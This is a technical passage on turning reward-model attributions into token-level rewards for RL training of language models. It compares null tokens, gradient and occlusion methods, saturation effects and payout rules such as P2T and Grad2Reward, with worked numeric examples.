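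A **mask token** is the closest input to "no information", provided the model was trained with one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) computes integrated gradients for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. The paper argues that this training makes the mask a learned representation of missing information, a role that zero vectors and padding never acquire in autoregressive models. Most reward models are built on autoregressive models, so they have no mask token to use.

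**Sampled replacement words** keep the input close to real text, but they change what the credit means. The earlier medical answer scores 1.8 with the word "not" and 0.3 without it. If the sampler picks "not" 90% of the time and its other picks all give a score of 0.3, the average score after replacement is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.65. The credit for "not" is then 0.15, compared with 1.5 from plain occlusion.

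A credit of 0.15 seems far too low as an explanation of the score, because the answer is dangerous without "not", but it makes more sense as a training reward. If the sampler is the policy itself, the credit measures how much better the word is than the policy's average choice, which is close to the definition of an advantage. The policy already writes "not" nine times out of ten, so it has little to learn from this token. The main difference is that the credit keeps the rest of the response fixed, whereas a true advantage accounts for how the policy would have continued after a different word.

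Scoring several replacements exactly at each position takes several times as much compute as occlusion. With the one-pass estimate, the trainer can instead compare each token's embedding with the average of the candidate embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This adds very little computation but, like Hu and colleagues' method, requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokeniser.

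**Averaging over many references** avoids relying on a single arbitrary one. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data. With a single-colour reference, pixels of that colour get no attribution. Averaging avoids this problem, but it needs more samples before the attributions add up correctly, and they point out that the user still has to choose a distribution to draw from. In text, the fortieth token of one response has no natural counterpart in another, so comparing responses position by position is fairly arbitrary. Averaging over replacements for one token at a time seems more sensible.

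### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

An attribution depends on two scores, and training may have shaped only one of them. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the user replaces the word with the mask token and compares the outputs. But the fine-tuning data never included a mask token, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and other details of training. The explanation therefore partly reflects these factors rather than what the model learned about the word.

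Preference training corrects the gap between a reward model's scores for two real responses, but it doesn't directly correct the score of a response with a padding token in the middle. So two reward models trained on the same pairs with different random seeds could agree closely on real responses and still assign different credit to the tokens in those responses.

Hase and colleagues compared their five ways of removing tokens by training ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks, removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measuring the loss of accuracy. Every method removed the same amount of text, so they attribute the differences to how unfamiliar the inputs were. Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy least. On film-review sentiment, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up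 to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masking.

Averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, which is surprising because those inputs look the most like real text. This may be partly because a generator filling in half of a film review can invent praise or criticism that wasn't there. If so, the result is weaker evidence against replacing a single word in an otherwise complete response.

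Their remedy, training on copies of the examples with tokens removed, improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between types of replacement. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, masking the most influential tokens they could find lowered a standard model's confidence by 73 points and the retrained model's by 48. This suggests that much of the original effect came from the inputs being unusual. The problem varies by dataset, since the corresponding drops were 88 and 86 points on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

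A developer could try the same remedy on a reward model by also training it on preference pairs with some tokens replaced by the null token. Keeping the original preference label would be reasonable if only a few tokens were replaced, but replacing most of them might remove the reason for the preference.

Tests that remove the highest-ranked inputs can't show which reference is best, because the tester also has to choose what to put in their place. Sturmfels and colleagues compared references on 1,000 images by removing the highest-ranked pixels. References drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise did well in general. A blurred reference did particularly well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

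### Padding against three alternatives in training

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test for token rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four null vectors and measured its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each problem. They also trained it with no redistribution inside a step, so that every token received the score of its step, and this version reached an average accuracy of 50.6%.

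| Null vector | Average accuracy | Gain over no redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% | +3.2 |
| Vocabulary mean | 52.5% | +1.9 |
| Zero vector | 51.4% | +0.8 |
| End-of-sequence token | 50.3% | −0.3 |

The choice of null vector changed results by up to 3.5 points, slightly more than the largest gain from redistribution. With the end-of-sequence token as the null vector, redistribution brought no improvement.

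Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by how neutral each vector is. Padding almost never appears inside a response, so it carries little meaning there. The end-of-sequence token they tested closes a turn in Qwen's chat format, and they argue that it signals completion, which is part of what the reward model scores. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean carry no such signal, but they are artificial. Wu and colleagues suggest that substituting them takes the input outside the training distribution and makes the linear estimate less reliable.

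This explanation is plausible, but an unfamiliar null vector can't disturb the network's computation in the one-pass method. The method runs the reward model only on the real response, and the null vector enters afterwards, through the inner product g_i · e_∅. An unfamiliar vector can only make the estimate a poor guide to what a real substitution would do, or make that substitution a poor definition of credit. Comparing the estimates with exact occlusion for each null vector would help separate these two possibilities.

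The differences may also be partly noise. Neither version of the paper reports repeated training runs with different random seeds. Two of the seven benchmarks, AIME24 and AIME25, have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger ones. A policy that reliably solved three more of those 60 problems would raise the average by 1.4 points, more than the gap between padding and the vocabulary mean. The 3.5-point gap between padding and the end-of-sequence token is harder to attribute to noise, but it still comes from one reported result for each.

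It is also unclear which method produced these numbers. Wu and colleagues' conference version reports the same four results as the later version but describes a different payout rule. The conference version uses a softmax and gives the token rewards a weight of 0.1 for this model, while the later version uses absolute values and a weight of 1.0. Identical results presumably come from the same training runs, so at most one of these descriptions can be correct. The difference matters for interpreting the ablation because, as the linear example shows, shifting all tokens by the same amount has no effect under a softmax but can move most of the credit to a different token under absolute values.

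Another pair of results, 52.6% and 53.8%, has different labels in the two versions. The conference version labels them "vanilla" and "integrated" gradients, while the later version labels them signed and absolute-value rewards. If the earlier labels are correct, the paper contains a small test of integrated gradients as a training reward, and the 53.8% for padding may come from that method. But the conference version doesn't give a formula for the integrated variant, and the equation number in its table refers to the formula for the GRPO advantage.

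Developers can check how much the null vector matters for their own reward model without training a policy. Once the backward pass has produced the gradients, trying another null vector takes one more inner product per token. On a few hundred responses, they could count how many token rewards change sign or move into the top tenth when padding replaces the vocabulary mean as the null vector. The choice probably matters little for that model if few do, but if many do, the token rewards depend heavily on a choice that played no part in the reward model's training.

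## Saturation and redundancy

Under saturation, the score is flat around the real token but steep further away, so a gradient method can give the token almost no credit even though the score depends on it. Exact occlusion still gives it credit, because removing the token changes the score a lot. Redundancy is harder to detect. If two tokens have the same effect and either one is enough, the score drops only when both are removed, so occlusion also gives each of them zero credit.

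### A flat slope at the real token

Take a scorer with a single token, where x is 1 for the real token and 0 for the null token:

F(x) = σ(10x − 5)

The output F is 0.993 with the token (x = 1) and 0.007 without it (x = 0), so occlusion gives the token 0.987. The slope is 10·F·(1 − F), which is only 0.066 at x = 1, so the one-pass gradient estimate is about 15 times too small. About 92% of the rise happens between x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, but the one-pass estimate uses only the slope at x = 1.

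Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.987 because it satisfies completeness. On a curve this simple, five evenly spaced points are enough to give 0.980, but two points give 1.283 because one lands on the steepest part.

The estimate can also be too large. For σ(10x − 10), removing the token changes the output by 0.5, but the slope at the real token is 2.5. The one-pass estimate would rank this token far above the previous one, although removing it changes the output about half as much.

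### Two tokens that do the same job

The two good tokens of the three-token scorer make the same point, and occlusion and the gradient estimate both give them zero. Occlusion fails because it never removes both tokens at once. The linear approximation adds no error here, since the gradient estimate matches occlusion exactly.

If a policy states a correct conclusion and then restates it, occlusion may give it no credit for reaching the conclusion, because removing either statement leaves the other in place. A reward of zero is reasonable for the restatement, which added nothing, but not for the first statement.

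Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit equally on that scorer, but integrated gradients can give no credit to a redundant token that is slightly weaker than the other. *IG2* (2024) illustrates this with a maximum. Suppose the score is max(x1, x2), the real values are 1 and 0.9, and both null values are 0. Along the straight path, x2 is always smaller than x1, so its gradient is zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives credits of 1 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45.

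*IG2* replaces the straight path and the fixed reference input with ones computed from the model's gradients, so the smaller input gets some credit. This could be a problem for token rewards, because each response would have its own reference input, and the credits of two responses to the same prompt would no longer be measured from the same starting score.

A ceiling on the output can make tokens redundant even if no two have the same meaning. Suppose the curve F is spread over ten tokens, each of which adds 1 to the value inside the sigmoid. Removing one token lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.982, so its occlusion credit is 0.011. The ten credits add up to only 0.11, although removing all ten tokens lowers the output by 0.987, because any nine tokens are enough to keep the output near its maximum.

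### Where the output levels off

A reward model trained on preference pairs usually has no such ceiling, because its last layer is linear. The sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model is part of the training loss, so attribution of the score does not pass through it.

A process reward model often outputs the probability p that a step is correct. If p = σ(u), where u is the logit (the value before the sigmoid), then

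∇p = p(1 − p) ∇u

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) derive the same factor for image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They note that the paper on DeepLift, an older attribution method, recommends attributing the output before the final softmax for this reason.

Whether the sigmoid's factor matters depends on how attributions are converted into rewards. Wu and colleagues divide each token's attribution by the total for its step. All tokens in a step have the same p, so the factor cancels and each token's share is the same as if the method had attributed the logit. This fails if the program computes the sigmoid in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and p is above about 0.998. In that case, p rounds to 1, so 1 − p and all the gradients become exactly zero.

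Their rule also treats step scores as positive for correct steps and negative for incorrect ones, but a plain probability is never negative. A probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1 would fit the rule but would be just as flat at both ends. A logit would also fit, and it has no upper limit.

### A confident judge

The payout rule makes matters worse for the judge that Zhang and colleagues use. They attribute log p, where p is the judge's probability for its verdict. Let u be the log-odds of the verdict, log(p/(1 − p)), so that p = σ(u). The derivative of log σ(u) with respect to u is 1 − σ(u), so

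∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇u

As the judge becomes more confident, every attribution shrinks towards zero. The factor doesn't cancel in their softmax, which depends on the differences between attributions. Suppose three tokens contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the log-odds by the gradient estimate, and the softmax temperature is 1:

| Judge's probability | Attributions | Shares of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51%, 31%, 19% |
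| 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37%, 33%, 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 34%, 33%, 33% |

When the judge's probability is 0.99, the token rewards are almost uniform, even though the tokens' effects on the log-odds differ as much as they do at lower probabilities. The rewards therefore differ most between tokens when the judge is least confident, and those verdicts are probably also the most likely to be wrong. If the judge grows more confident as the policy improves, the rewards will become more uniform during training.

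A lower softmax temperature would sharpen the shares. Zhang and colleagues include a temperature τ in their formula but give no value for it. The 0.7 in their training details is the temperature for sampling responses. But no single value of τ works at every level of confidence. With τ = 0.01, the shares at p = 0.99 become 67%, 24% and 9%, but at p = 0.5 the first token gets nearly 100%.

A better attribution method hardly helps either, because the judge's log-probability can't rise above zero, and near that limit there is little to divide among the tokens. At p = 0.99, exact occlusion gives the first token 0.062 instead of 0.020, but the shares are still 35%, 33% and 32%. If the null response lacks only these three contributions, integrated gradients gives shares of 35%, 33% and 31%.

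Attributing the log-odds solves this problem. The trainer divides each attribution by 1 − p, which takes no extra pass through the judge, and the shares are then 67%, 24% and 9% at any level of confidence. Zhang and colleagues avoid the 1 − p factor in their mathematics experiments by differentiating a reward model's score directly.

### Attention inside the network

An unbounded score can still saturate, because parts of the network level off before the last layer. The best evidence comes from research on the internal components of language models. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces one internal value with its value from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. This needs a forward pass for every component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in value by the gradient. Wu and colleagues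 use the same formula, with a token embedding as the component and the null token as the replacement.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the true effects in Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. One test replaced values from a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with values from a prompt about Beijing and China. The gradient estimate found the most important components with less computation than any other fast method tested, but it missed some components with large effects. Many of these were attention keys and queries, the vectors that determine how much one position attends to another.

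The cause is the attention softmax. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, so the attention weight can follow a curve like F. When a head puts 99.3% of its attention on one token, the slope is almost zero, even if replacing the key would cut the weight to 0.7%. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes.

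Kramár and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to token rewards because it changes one key or query at a time, whereas replacing a token changes keys, queries and values in every layer. They are less confident in the gradient estimate for large components, such as whole layers, and suggest exact patching for those. A token embedding seems closer to a large component, since it is all the information the network receives about the token. Kramár and colleagues also tested how well the estimates rank components but not how accurate the estimated sizes are, and token rewards depend on those sizes.

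They also found that gradient estimates can be wrong when effects through different parts of the network nearly cancel. Suppose a token raises the score by 5 through one route and lowers it by 4.5 through another, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this error, they run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. For a 32-layer reward model, this would take about 32 backward passes, and the average would not show whether a token raises or lowers the score.

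The network itself can also create redundancy. Kramár and colleagues mention that later components sometimes change their behaviour to compensate for a patched one. A token could then have a small occlusion score even if nothing else in the text repeats it.

### Normalisation inside the network

Normalisation weakens gradient × embedding too, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove by how much. If V is the variance of the layer's input and ε is its small constant, the total attribution before the layer is only

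ε / (ε + V)

of the total after it. In the earlier RMSNorm example, where the mean square plays the part of the variance, this is the same 0.25%.

Using padding as the null token doesn't fully solve this for the one-pass estimate. Suppose a layer divides a two-coordinate embedding by its length, and the score is the first coordinate of the result. The real token is (1, 0) and the padding token is (0, 1). Replacing the real token with padding lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at the real token is zero, so the estimate is 0. More generally, any part g of the gradient that passes through such a layer satisfies g · e = 0, so g · (e − e_∅) reduces to −g · e_∅. The real token's embedding then affects the estimate only through the gradient. Residual connections bypass the layer and restore some of the missing effect, by an amount that varies between models.

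Ali and colleagues propose treating the layer's divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the two-coordinate example, the score becomes the first coordinate, and the estimate is exactly 1. They also treat attention weights as constants. The change takes a few lines of code and no extra computation.

They tested it on nine classification datasets, mostly text. For text, they started from a sentence of unknown-word tokens, restored the real words in order of attribution, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a film-review dataset, gradient × embedding scored 0.847. Holding the attention weights fixed raised this to 0.855, holding the divisors fixed raised it to 0.907, and holding both fixed raised it to 0.908. Holding both fixed beat the ordinary gradient on all nine datasets.

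Fixing the attention weights removes a token's credit for changing where other positions attend, an effect that Kramár and colleagues' correction tries to measure more accurately. If the word "not" affects a score mainly in that way, its credit could disappear. Fixing the divisors doesn't have this drawback and accounts for nearly all the improvement on SST-2, so a trainer could fix only those. Kramár and colleagues also expect fixed divisors to help when patching large components, though they did not test this.

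### The flat part of a path

Integrated gradients captures the steep part of a path, but it also includes the flat part, which can contribute more to the attribution than its small effect on the output justifies.

Miglani and colleagues measured this on 2,500 photographs with three image classifiers. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed attributions for each part separately. To compare the two rankings, they removed pixels once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, then measured the gap between the two output curves, where a larger gap means a better ranking.

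| Classifier | Point on the path where the split falls | Size of late attributions relative to early ones | Gap, full path | Gap, early part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

The late part accounts for only a tenth of the change in the logit, but its attributions are larger. They are positive and negative values that mostly cancel in the total, so a completeness check would not detect them. Attributing the logit did not prevent the problem because the logit itself levelled off.

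Their remedy is to stop the path at the split. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) similarly concentrates on the region where the output changes fastest. In one of its examples, the gradient 2% of the way along the path was enough for an excellent explanation.

Both results come from images, and the same remedies could make attributions worse on a reward model. If the null vector is zero, stopping early could keep only the start of the path, which Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues found to be distorted in Llama 3.2. The stopping rule also assumes that the output rises. If a bad response scores below the null response, the rule as written stops at the start of the path and gives every token zero.

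Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before relying on the total. Reward-model trainers could do this for a few dozen responses to see whether the score has a long flat stretch and where it begins.

### Choosing a remedy

This table shows the two failures in separate examples. The ten-token case is the one where each token adds 1 inside the sigmoid, and the duplicates are tokens 1 and 2 of the three-token scorer.

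| Method | One token, F(x) | Ten tokens under one ceiling | Two duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient | 0.066 | 0.007 each | 0 each |
| One-pass gradient of the logit | 10 | 1 each | 0 each (the score has no sigmoid) |
| Occlusion of single tokens | 0.987 | 0.011 each | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.099 each | 0.5 each |
| Occlusion of the whole group | 0.987 | 0.987 for all ten | 1 for the pair |

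Attributing the logit or the log-odds is the easiest choice to justify because it adds almost no computation. It removes the ceiling at the output and the redundancy that the ceiling creates, but it doesn't help with duplicates in the text or saturation inside the network. Kramár and colleagues point out that a difference between two logits depends on the alternative answer, which may be arbitrary in open text. For a judge that chooses between True and False, the alternative is obvious.

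Adding steps along a path helps with both failures but introduces noise from flat stretches and from inputs that aren't real text. Under the earlier GPU assumptions, five steps would take about 6 minutes of GPU time per update. Five steps were enough for the sigmoid above, but a real reward model may need many more.

Occluding spans keeps most of the response as real text. It also corrects for the opposite of redundancy, where tokens affect the score only in combination. If the score is x1·x2, single-token occlusion gives each token a credit of 1, although removing both lowers the score by only 1. For a 500-token response with 25 sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes 25 forward passes, or about 15 minutes of GPU time per update. But sentence credits still have to be divided among tokens, and a conclusion restated three paragraphs later falls in a different span. Testing every pair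 of sentences would detect such repetition, but would take 300 passes per response and about three GPU-hours per update.

Removing tokens at random avoids having to guess which spans to remove together. Kramár and colleagues describe a version that patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that include a component with that of the sets that don't. With two duplicate tokens, if each mask removes a token with probability q, each duplicate gets a credit of q, because its removal matters only when the other is also gone. Removing 10% of the tokens therefore gives each duplicate a credit of 0.1, and a credit of 0.5 requires removing half the response. A third copy would reduce these credits to 0.01 and 0.25. Finding redundancy this way requires heavily damaged inputs, and a reward model's scores are least reliable on those.

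How much of this extra computation is worthwhile depends on how common each failure is in the reward model being used. A trainer could check this on a sample of responses, first by comparing the gradient estimate with exact occlusion for each token. A large gap indicates saturation or another failure of the linear estimate. The trainer could also compare the sum of the occlusion scores in a sentence with the effect of removing the whole sentence, and a large gap there indicates that the tokens interact. The close match that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found between paragraphs and their sentences may not hold for a reasoning model that checks and restates its own work, because its responses probably contain more repetition than the documents they tested.

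## Turning attributions into rewards

The rule for converting attributions into rewards determines whether a token that lowered the score is penalised or only rewarded less than its neighbours. It also determines whether the token rewards still add up to the response's score.

The rule for turning attributions into rewards can matter as much as the attribution method. In the UltraFeedback runs by Koo and colleagues, retuning the weights for SHAP changed the win rate by 7.0 points, more than the 5.4-point gap between SHAP and LIME at fixed weights.

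### Sign and total

The simplest rule pays each token its raw attribution. The others in use divide up a score R:

- Softmax shares: r_t = α_t·R, where α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k/τ). Here b_t is the attribution and τ is a temperature. Zhang and colleagues use this rule in Grad2Reward, and Koo and colleagues also take a softmax.
- Absolute-value shares on top of the step score: R_i = R_s + η·w_i·R_s, where w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|. This is the rule in the later version of P2T by Wu and colleagues. R_s is the score of the step, I_i is the attribution, and η sets the strength of the redistribution.
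- A signed variant of P2T: R_i = R_s + η·sign(I_i)·w_i·|R_s|.
- The rule in the conference version of P2T: R_i = R + ω·R·softmax(I)_i.

On the three-token scorer, integrated gradients gives the two good tokens 0.5 each and the flaw −0.5. The table applies each rule to these attributions, with τ = 1, η = 0.5 and ω = 0.6. The last column shows the rewards if the reward model subtracts 1 from every score, which leaves its preferences unchanged. For P2T, a negative score means the step is incorrect.

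| Payout rule | Token rewards at a score of 0.5 | Total | Token rewards at a score of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attributions | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 |
| Softmax shares | 0.21, 0.21, 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.21, −0.21, −0.08 |
| P2T, absolute values | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 1.75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| P2T, signed | 0.58, 0.58, 0.42 | 1.58 | −0.42, −0.42, −0.58 |
| P2T, conference version | 0.63, 0.63, 0.55 | 1.80 | −0.63, −0.63, −0.55 |

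Raw attributions keep their signs, but their total depends on the attribution method. With occlusion, a response that makes the good point once and has the flaw gets credits of 1 and −0.5. If it makes the point twice, the credits are 0, 0 and −0.5. The reward model scores both responses 0.5, but the repetition lowers the total credit from 0.5 to −0.5. A trainer can correct this by adding the difference between the score and the total credit to the last token's reward, which keeps the signs of the attributions and makes the rewards sum to the score.

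Dividing signed attributions by their sum is another way to try to keep both, but it is unstable when the sum is close to zero. If the flaw's attribution were −0.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the shares would be 50, 50 and −99. Softmax and absolute-value shares never exceed 1, which is probably part of their appeal.

Softmax shares preserve the total score but not the attributions' signs. They keep the tokens in the right order only when the score is positive. At a score of −0.5, the two good tokens get the largest penalties and the flaw gets the smallest, although only an arbitrary constant has changed. The average test rewards in Koo and colleagues' experiments were all above 4, so this probably affected few of their responses. But the LLaMA-7B policy that Li, Li and colleagues trained on Nectar started at an average reward of −1.845, where softmax shares would reverse the order in most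 responses. Negating the attributions before the softmax whenever the score is negative would correct the order.

Zhang and colleagues' judge doesn't have this problem. A rubric can give a negative weight to an undesirable criterion, such as being too verbose. The attributions then show which tokens made the judge answer True, and those tokens should get the largest penalties. The total is also easy to follow, because the method divides by the sum of the positive weights. If the weights are 5, 3 and −2 and the response meets the first and last criteria, its token rewards add up to (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

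A softmax also changes the proportions between tokens. In an example from Koo and colleagues, the response "I like apples" scores 2.1, and its tokens have Shapley values of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. These add up to the score, apart from rounding, so they could serve as rewards directly. After a softmax with a temperature of 1, the rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The value for "apples" is 3.7 times the value for "I" before the softmax and 2.3 times after it.

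### The size of P2T's bonus

P2T gives every token the full score of its step, plus a bonus that depends on the token's attribution. The shares w_i sum to 1, so the bonuses in a step sum to η·R_s, however long the step is. In a 200-token step with the default η of 0.5, the average bonus is 0.25% of the step score, while a token with a 10% share gets a bonus of 5%. Wu and colleagues keep the step score as a base because gradient attributions are noisy, and a few bad estimates could otherwise dominate the rewards.

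The token rewards in a step of N tokens therefore add up to (N + η)·R_s, or 200.5 times the step score in this example. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues claim that the token rewards add up exactly to the original reward, but the formula gives (N + ω)·R, and the later version omits the claim. The total matters little in their training, because P2T adds each token's reward to that token's advantage and never sums rewards over later tokens. PPO does sum them, so with PPO a correct step of 400 tokens would receive about twice as much reward as one of 200, and the policy would learn to pad its correct steps.

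P2T also doesn't subtract a group average from the token rewards. Suppose two of four responses are right, so the GRPO advantages are +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones, and the process reward model gives every step 0.8. With the default weight of 1, the advantages become about 1.8 and −0.2. The effect of adding the same amount to every token's advantage averages out over many samples, but it makes individual updates noisier.

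Wu and colleagues varied η with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on their seven mathematics benchmarks:

| η | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

They conclude that the method needs no careful tuning, but the pattern is odd. In a 200-token step, an η of 0.25 changes the average token's reward by 0.125%, yet accuracy rises by 2.9 points. Making the bonus up to four times as large changes accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

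A few tokens might hold most of the influence in a step. A token with half of it would get a 12.5% bonus at η = 0.25, and such tokens could be the ones that matter. Many steps may also be much shorter than 200 tokens. Otherwise, the improvement could come partly from variation between runs, or the training code might scale the bonus differently from the formula.

The conference version reports the same four accuracies for values of ω in the softmax rule, but its stated default of 0.6 is not one of those values. It also multiplies the token rewards for this model by 0.1. In a 200-token step with a score of 1, the average bonus would then be 0.0003, added to advantages of around 1. A change that small seems unlikely to add three points. Comparing both formulas with the released code would help anyone reproducing P2T choose between them.

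### P2T and the sign of an attribution

The signed variant of P2T reached 52.6%, against 53.8% for absolute values. This is surprising because only the signed variant, among the P2T rules in the earlier table, treats the flaw worse than the good tokens in both correct and incorrect steps. The absolute-value rule treats all three tokens alike. In an incorrect step, it gives a large penalty to the token that caused the failure, as Wu and colleagues intend, but it penalizes a token that raised the score just as strongly by the same amount. The conference rule is worse in incorrect steps, because it gives the smallest penalty to the token that lowered the score most.

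Wu and colleagues suggest that the signed variant does worse because its positive and negative terms are usually unbalanced within a step. If the positive attributions add up to P and the negative ones to −M, the bonuses add up to

η·|R_s|·(P − M)/(P + M)

This varies from step to step, whereas the absolute-value rule always adds η·R_s. But the sum can't exceed η·|R_s| in either direction, which is at most 0.25% of the base reward in a 200-token step, so the imbalance could have only a very small direct effect.

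Errors in the attributions are another possible explanation. Changing the null token can reverse the sign of a token's attribution. A wrong sign turns a bonus into a penalty under the signed rule but has no effect under the absolute-value rule. Absolute values would then be a reasonable choice for noisy attributions, though not for accurate ones.

The comparison may be between plain and integrated gradients rather than about signs, since the conference version labels the same two results that way. That version also varies an undefined setting m from 2 to 5, with accuracies of 53.8%, 53.4% and 53.0% for the last three values, and m could plausibly be the number of points on an integration path. The two results are therefore weak evidence that discarding the sign helps.

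### Returns in Grad2Reward

Unlike P2T, Grad2Reward adds the rewards of all later tokens to each token's own reward to get its return. It then subtracts the mean return over all positions in the group and divides by the standard deviation to get the token's advantage.

For example, a group might contain two four-token responses, a successful one with a reward of 1 and a failed one with a reward of 0. Splitting the reward equally gives each token in the successful response 0.25. The mean of the eight returns is 2.5/8 = 0.3125, and the standard deviation is 0.370.

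| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, successful response | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, successful response | 1.86 | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
| Return, failed response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, failed response | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The last token of the successful response gets a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. Plain GRPO would give all four tokens an advantage of +1. In long responses with equal shares and a 50% success rate, about the last quarter of each successful response gets negative advantages. If every response succeeds, the last half of each response gets them, whereas plain GRPO would leave the policy unchanged.

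A token's advantage also depends on the other response's length. If the failed response had 12 tokens instead of four, its extra zeros would lower the mean return to 0.156, and the successful response's last token would get a positive advantage.

The pooled mean mainly adds noise, because it is nearly the same whichever token the policy picks and its effect averages out over enough samples. Subtracting the mean return at the same position would remove much of this noise. In the example, the successful response's returns would then exceed the average by 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. Zhang and colleagues also test RLOO, an optimiser that compares a response only with the others in its group. In the example, RLOO gives the successful response four positive advantages, but if two responses were successful, both would get 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375.

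A more serious distortion, which doesn't average out, is that spreading the reward over tokens can weaken the incentive to get a late, decisive token right. For example, the last token of a four-token response might answer a yes-or-no question and alone determine whether the response succeeds. With a sparse reward, the right answer has a return of 1 and the wrong one has 0. With equal shares, the right answer's return is only 0.25, because the other 0.75 went to tokens the policy had already written. In a 500-token response it would be 0.002. The attributions have to give the decisive token most of the reward to match the sparse reward's incentive at that position. A softmax makes this difficult when the attributions are small, as they are with a confident judge.

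In their mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues also add the reward model's score V at the last token. According to the text, the other rewards are shares of the score, so the total would be 2V. But the algorithm pays the shares themselves:

r_t = α_t for t < T, and r_T = α_T + V

The total is then 1 + V, and a response with a score of −3 receives the same shares, adding up to 1, as a response with a score of 3. A negative score therefore can't reverse the order of the tokens. V also counts in full towards every token's return, so the incentive to get a decisive last token right remains. However, the shares also reward later tokens for having higher attributions than earlier ones, whether or not the solution improves. If V runs from 0 to 1, the shares can affect the returns as much as the score does, but if it runs from −10 to 10, they have little effect.

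### Does the optimal policy stay the same?

Koo and colleagues claim that any attribution method that fits an additive formula, including SHAP and LIME, leaves the optimal policy unchanged when its attributions become rewards. Their proof uses a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about adding rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a function that assigns each state a number called its potential. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the response so far. With γ = 1, all potentials except the first and last cancel when the added rewards are summed, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best, provided all complete responses have the same potential.

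Koo and colleagues define Φ at each token as a weight times the sum of the attributions up to that token. The differences in Φ are then the token rewards, as the proof requires. But Koo and colleagues compute the attributions from the complete response, so Φ depends on text that the policy hasn't generated yet.

Suppose a response has two tokens and a blank response scores 0. The first token scores 1 alone. The policy can follow it with either A or B. A is a qualification that scores 0 alone but raises the total to 2. B is a point that overlaps with the first token, so it scores 1 alone but raises the total only to 1.5. The table uses Shapley values and a softmax with a temperature of 1.

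| Second token | Score | Shapley values | Softmax rewards | Prefix differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.46, 0.54 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.5 |

After the first token, Koo and colleagues' Φ would be proportional to 1.5 if A comes next and to 0.75 if B does. The state is the same in both cases, so Φ is not a function of the state and the theorem doesn't apply. The potential at the end of the response also varies, because it is proportional to the sum of all the attributions.

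The conclusion still holds for the rewards they use, for a simpler reason. The softmax shares add up to 1, as do the weights on the shares and the sparse reward, so the rewards for each response add up to its original score. This meets the condition in *RUDDER* without requiring an additive attribution method. Without the softmax, LIME attributions could change the optimal policy because they needn't add up to the difference in score, even though LIME fits the additive formula.

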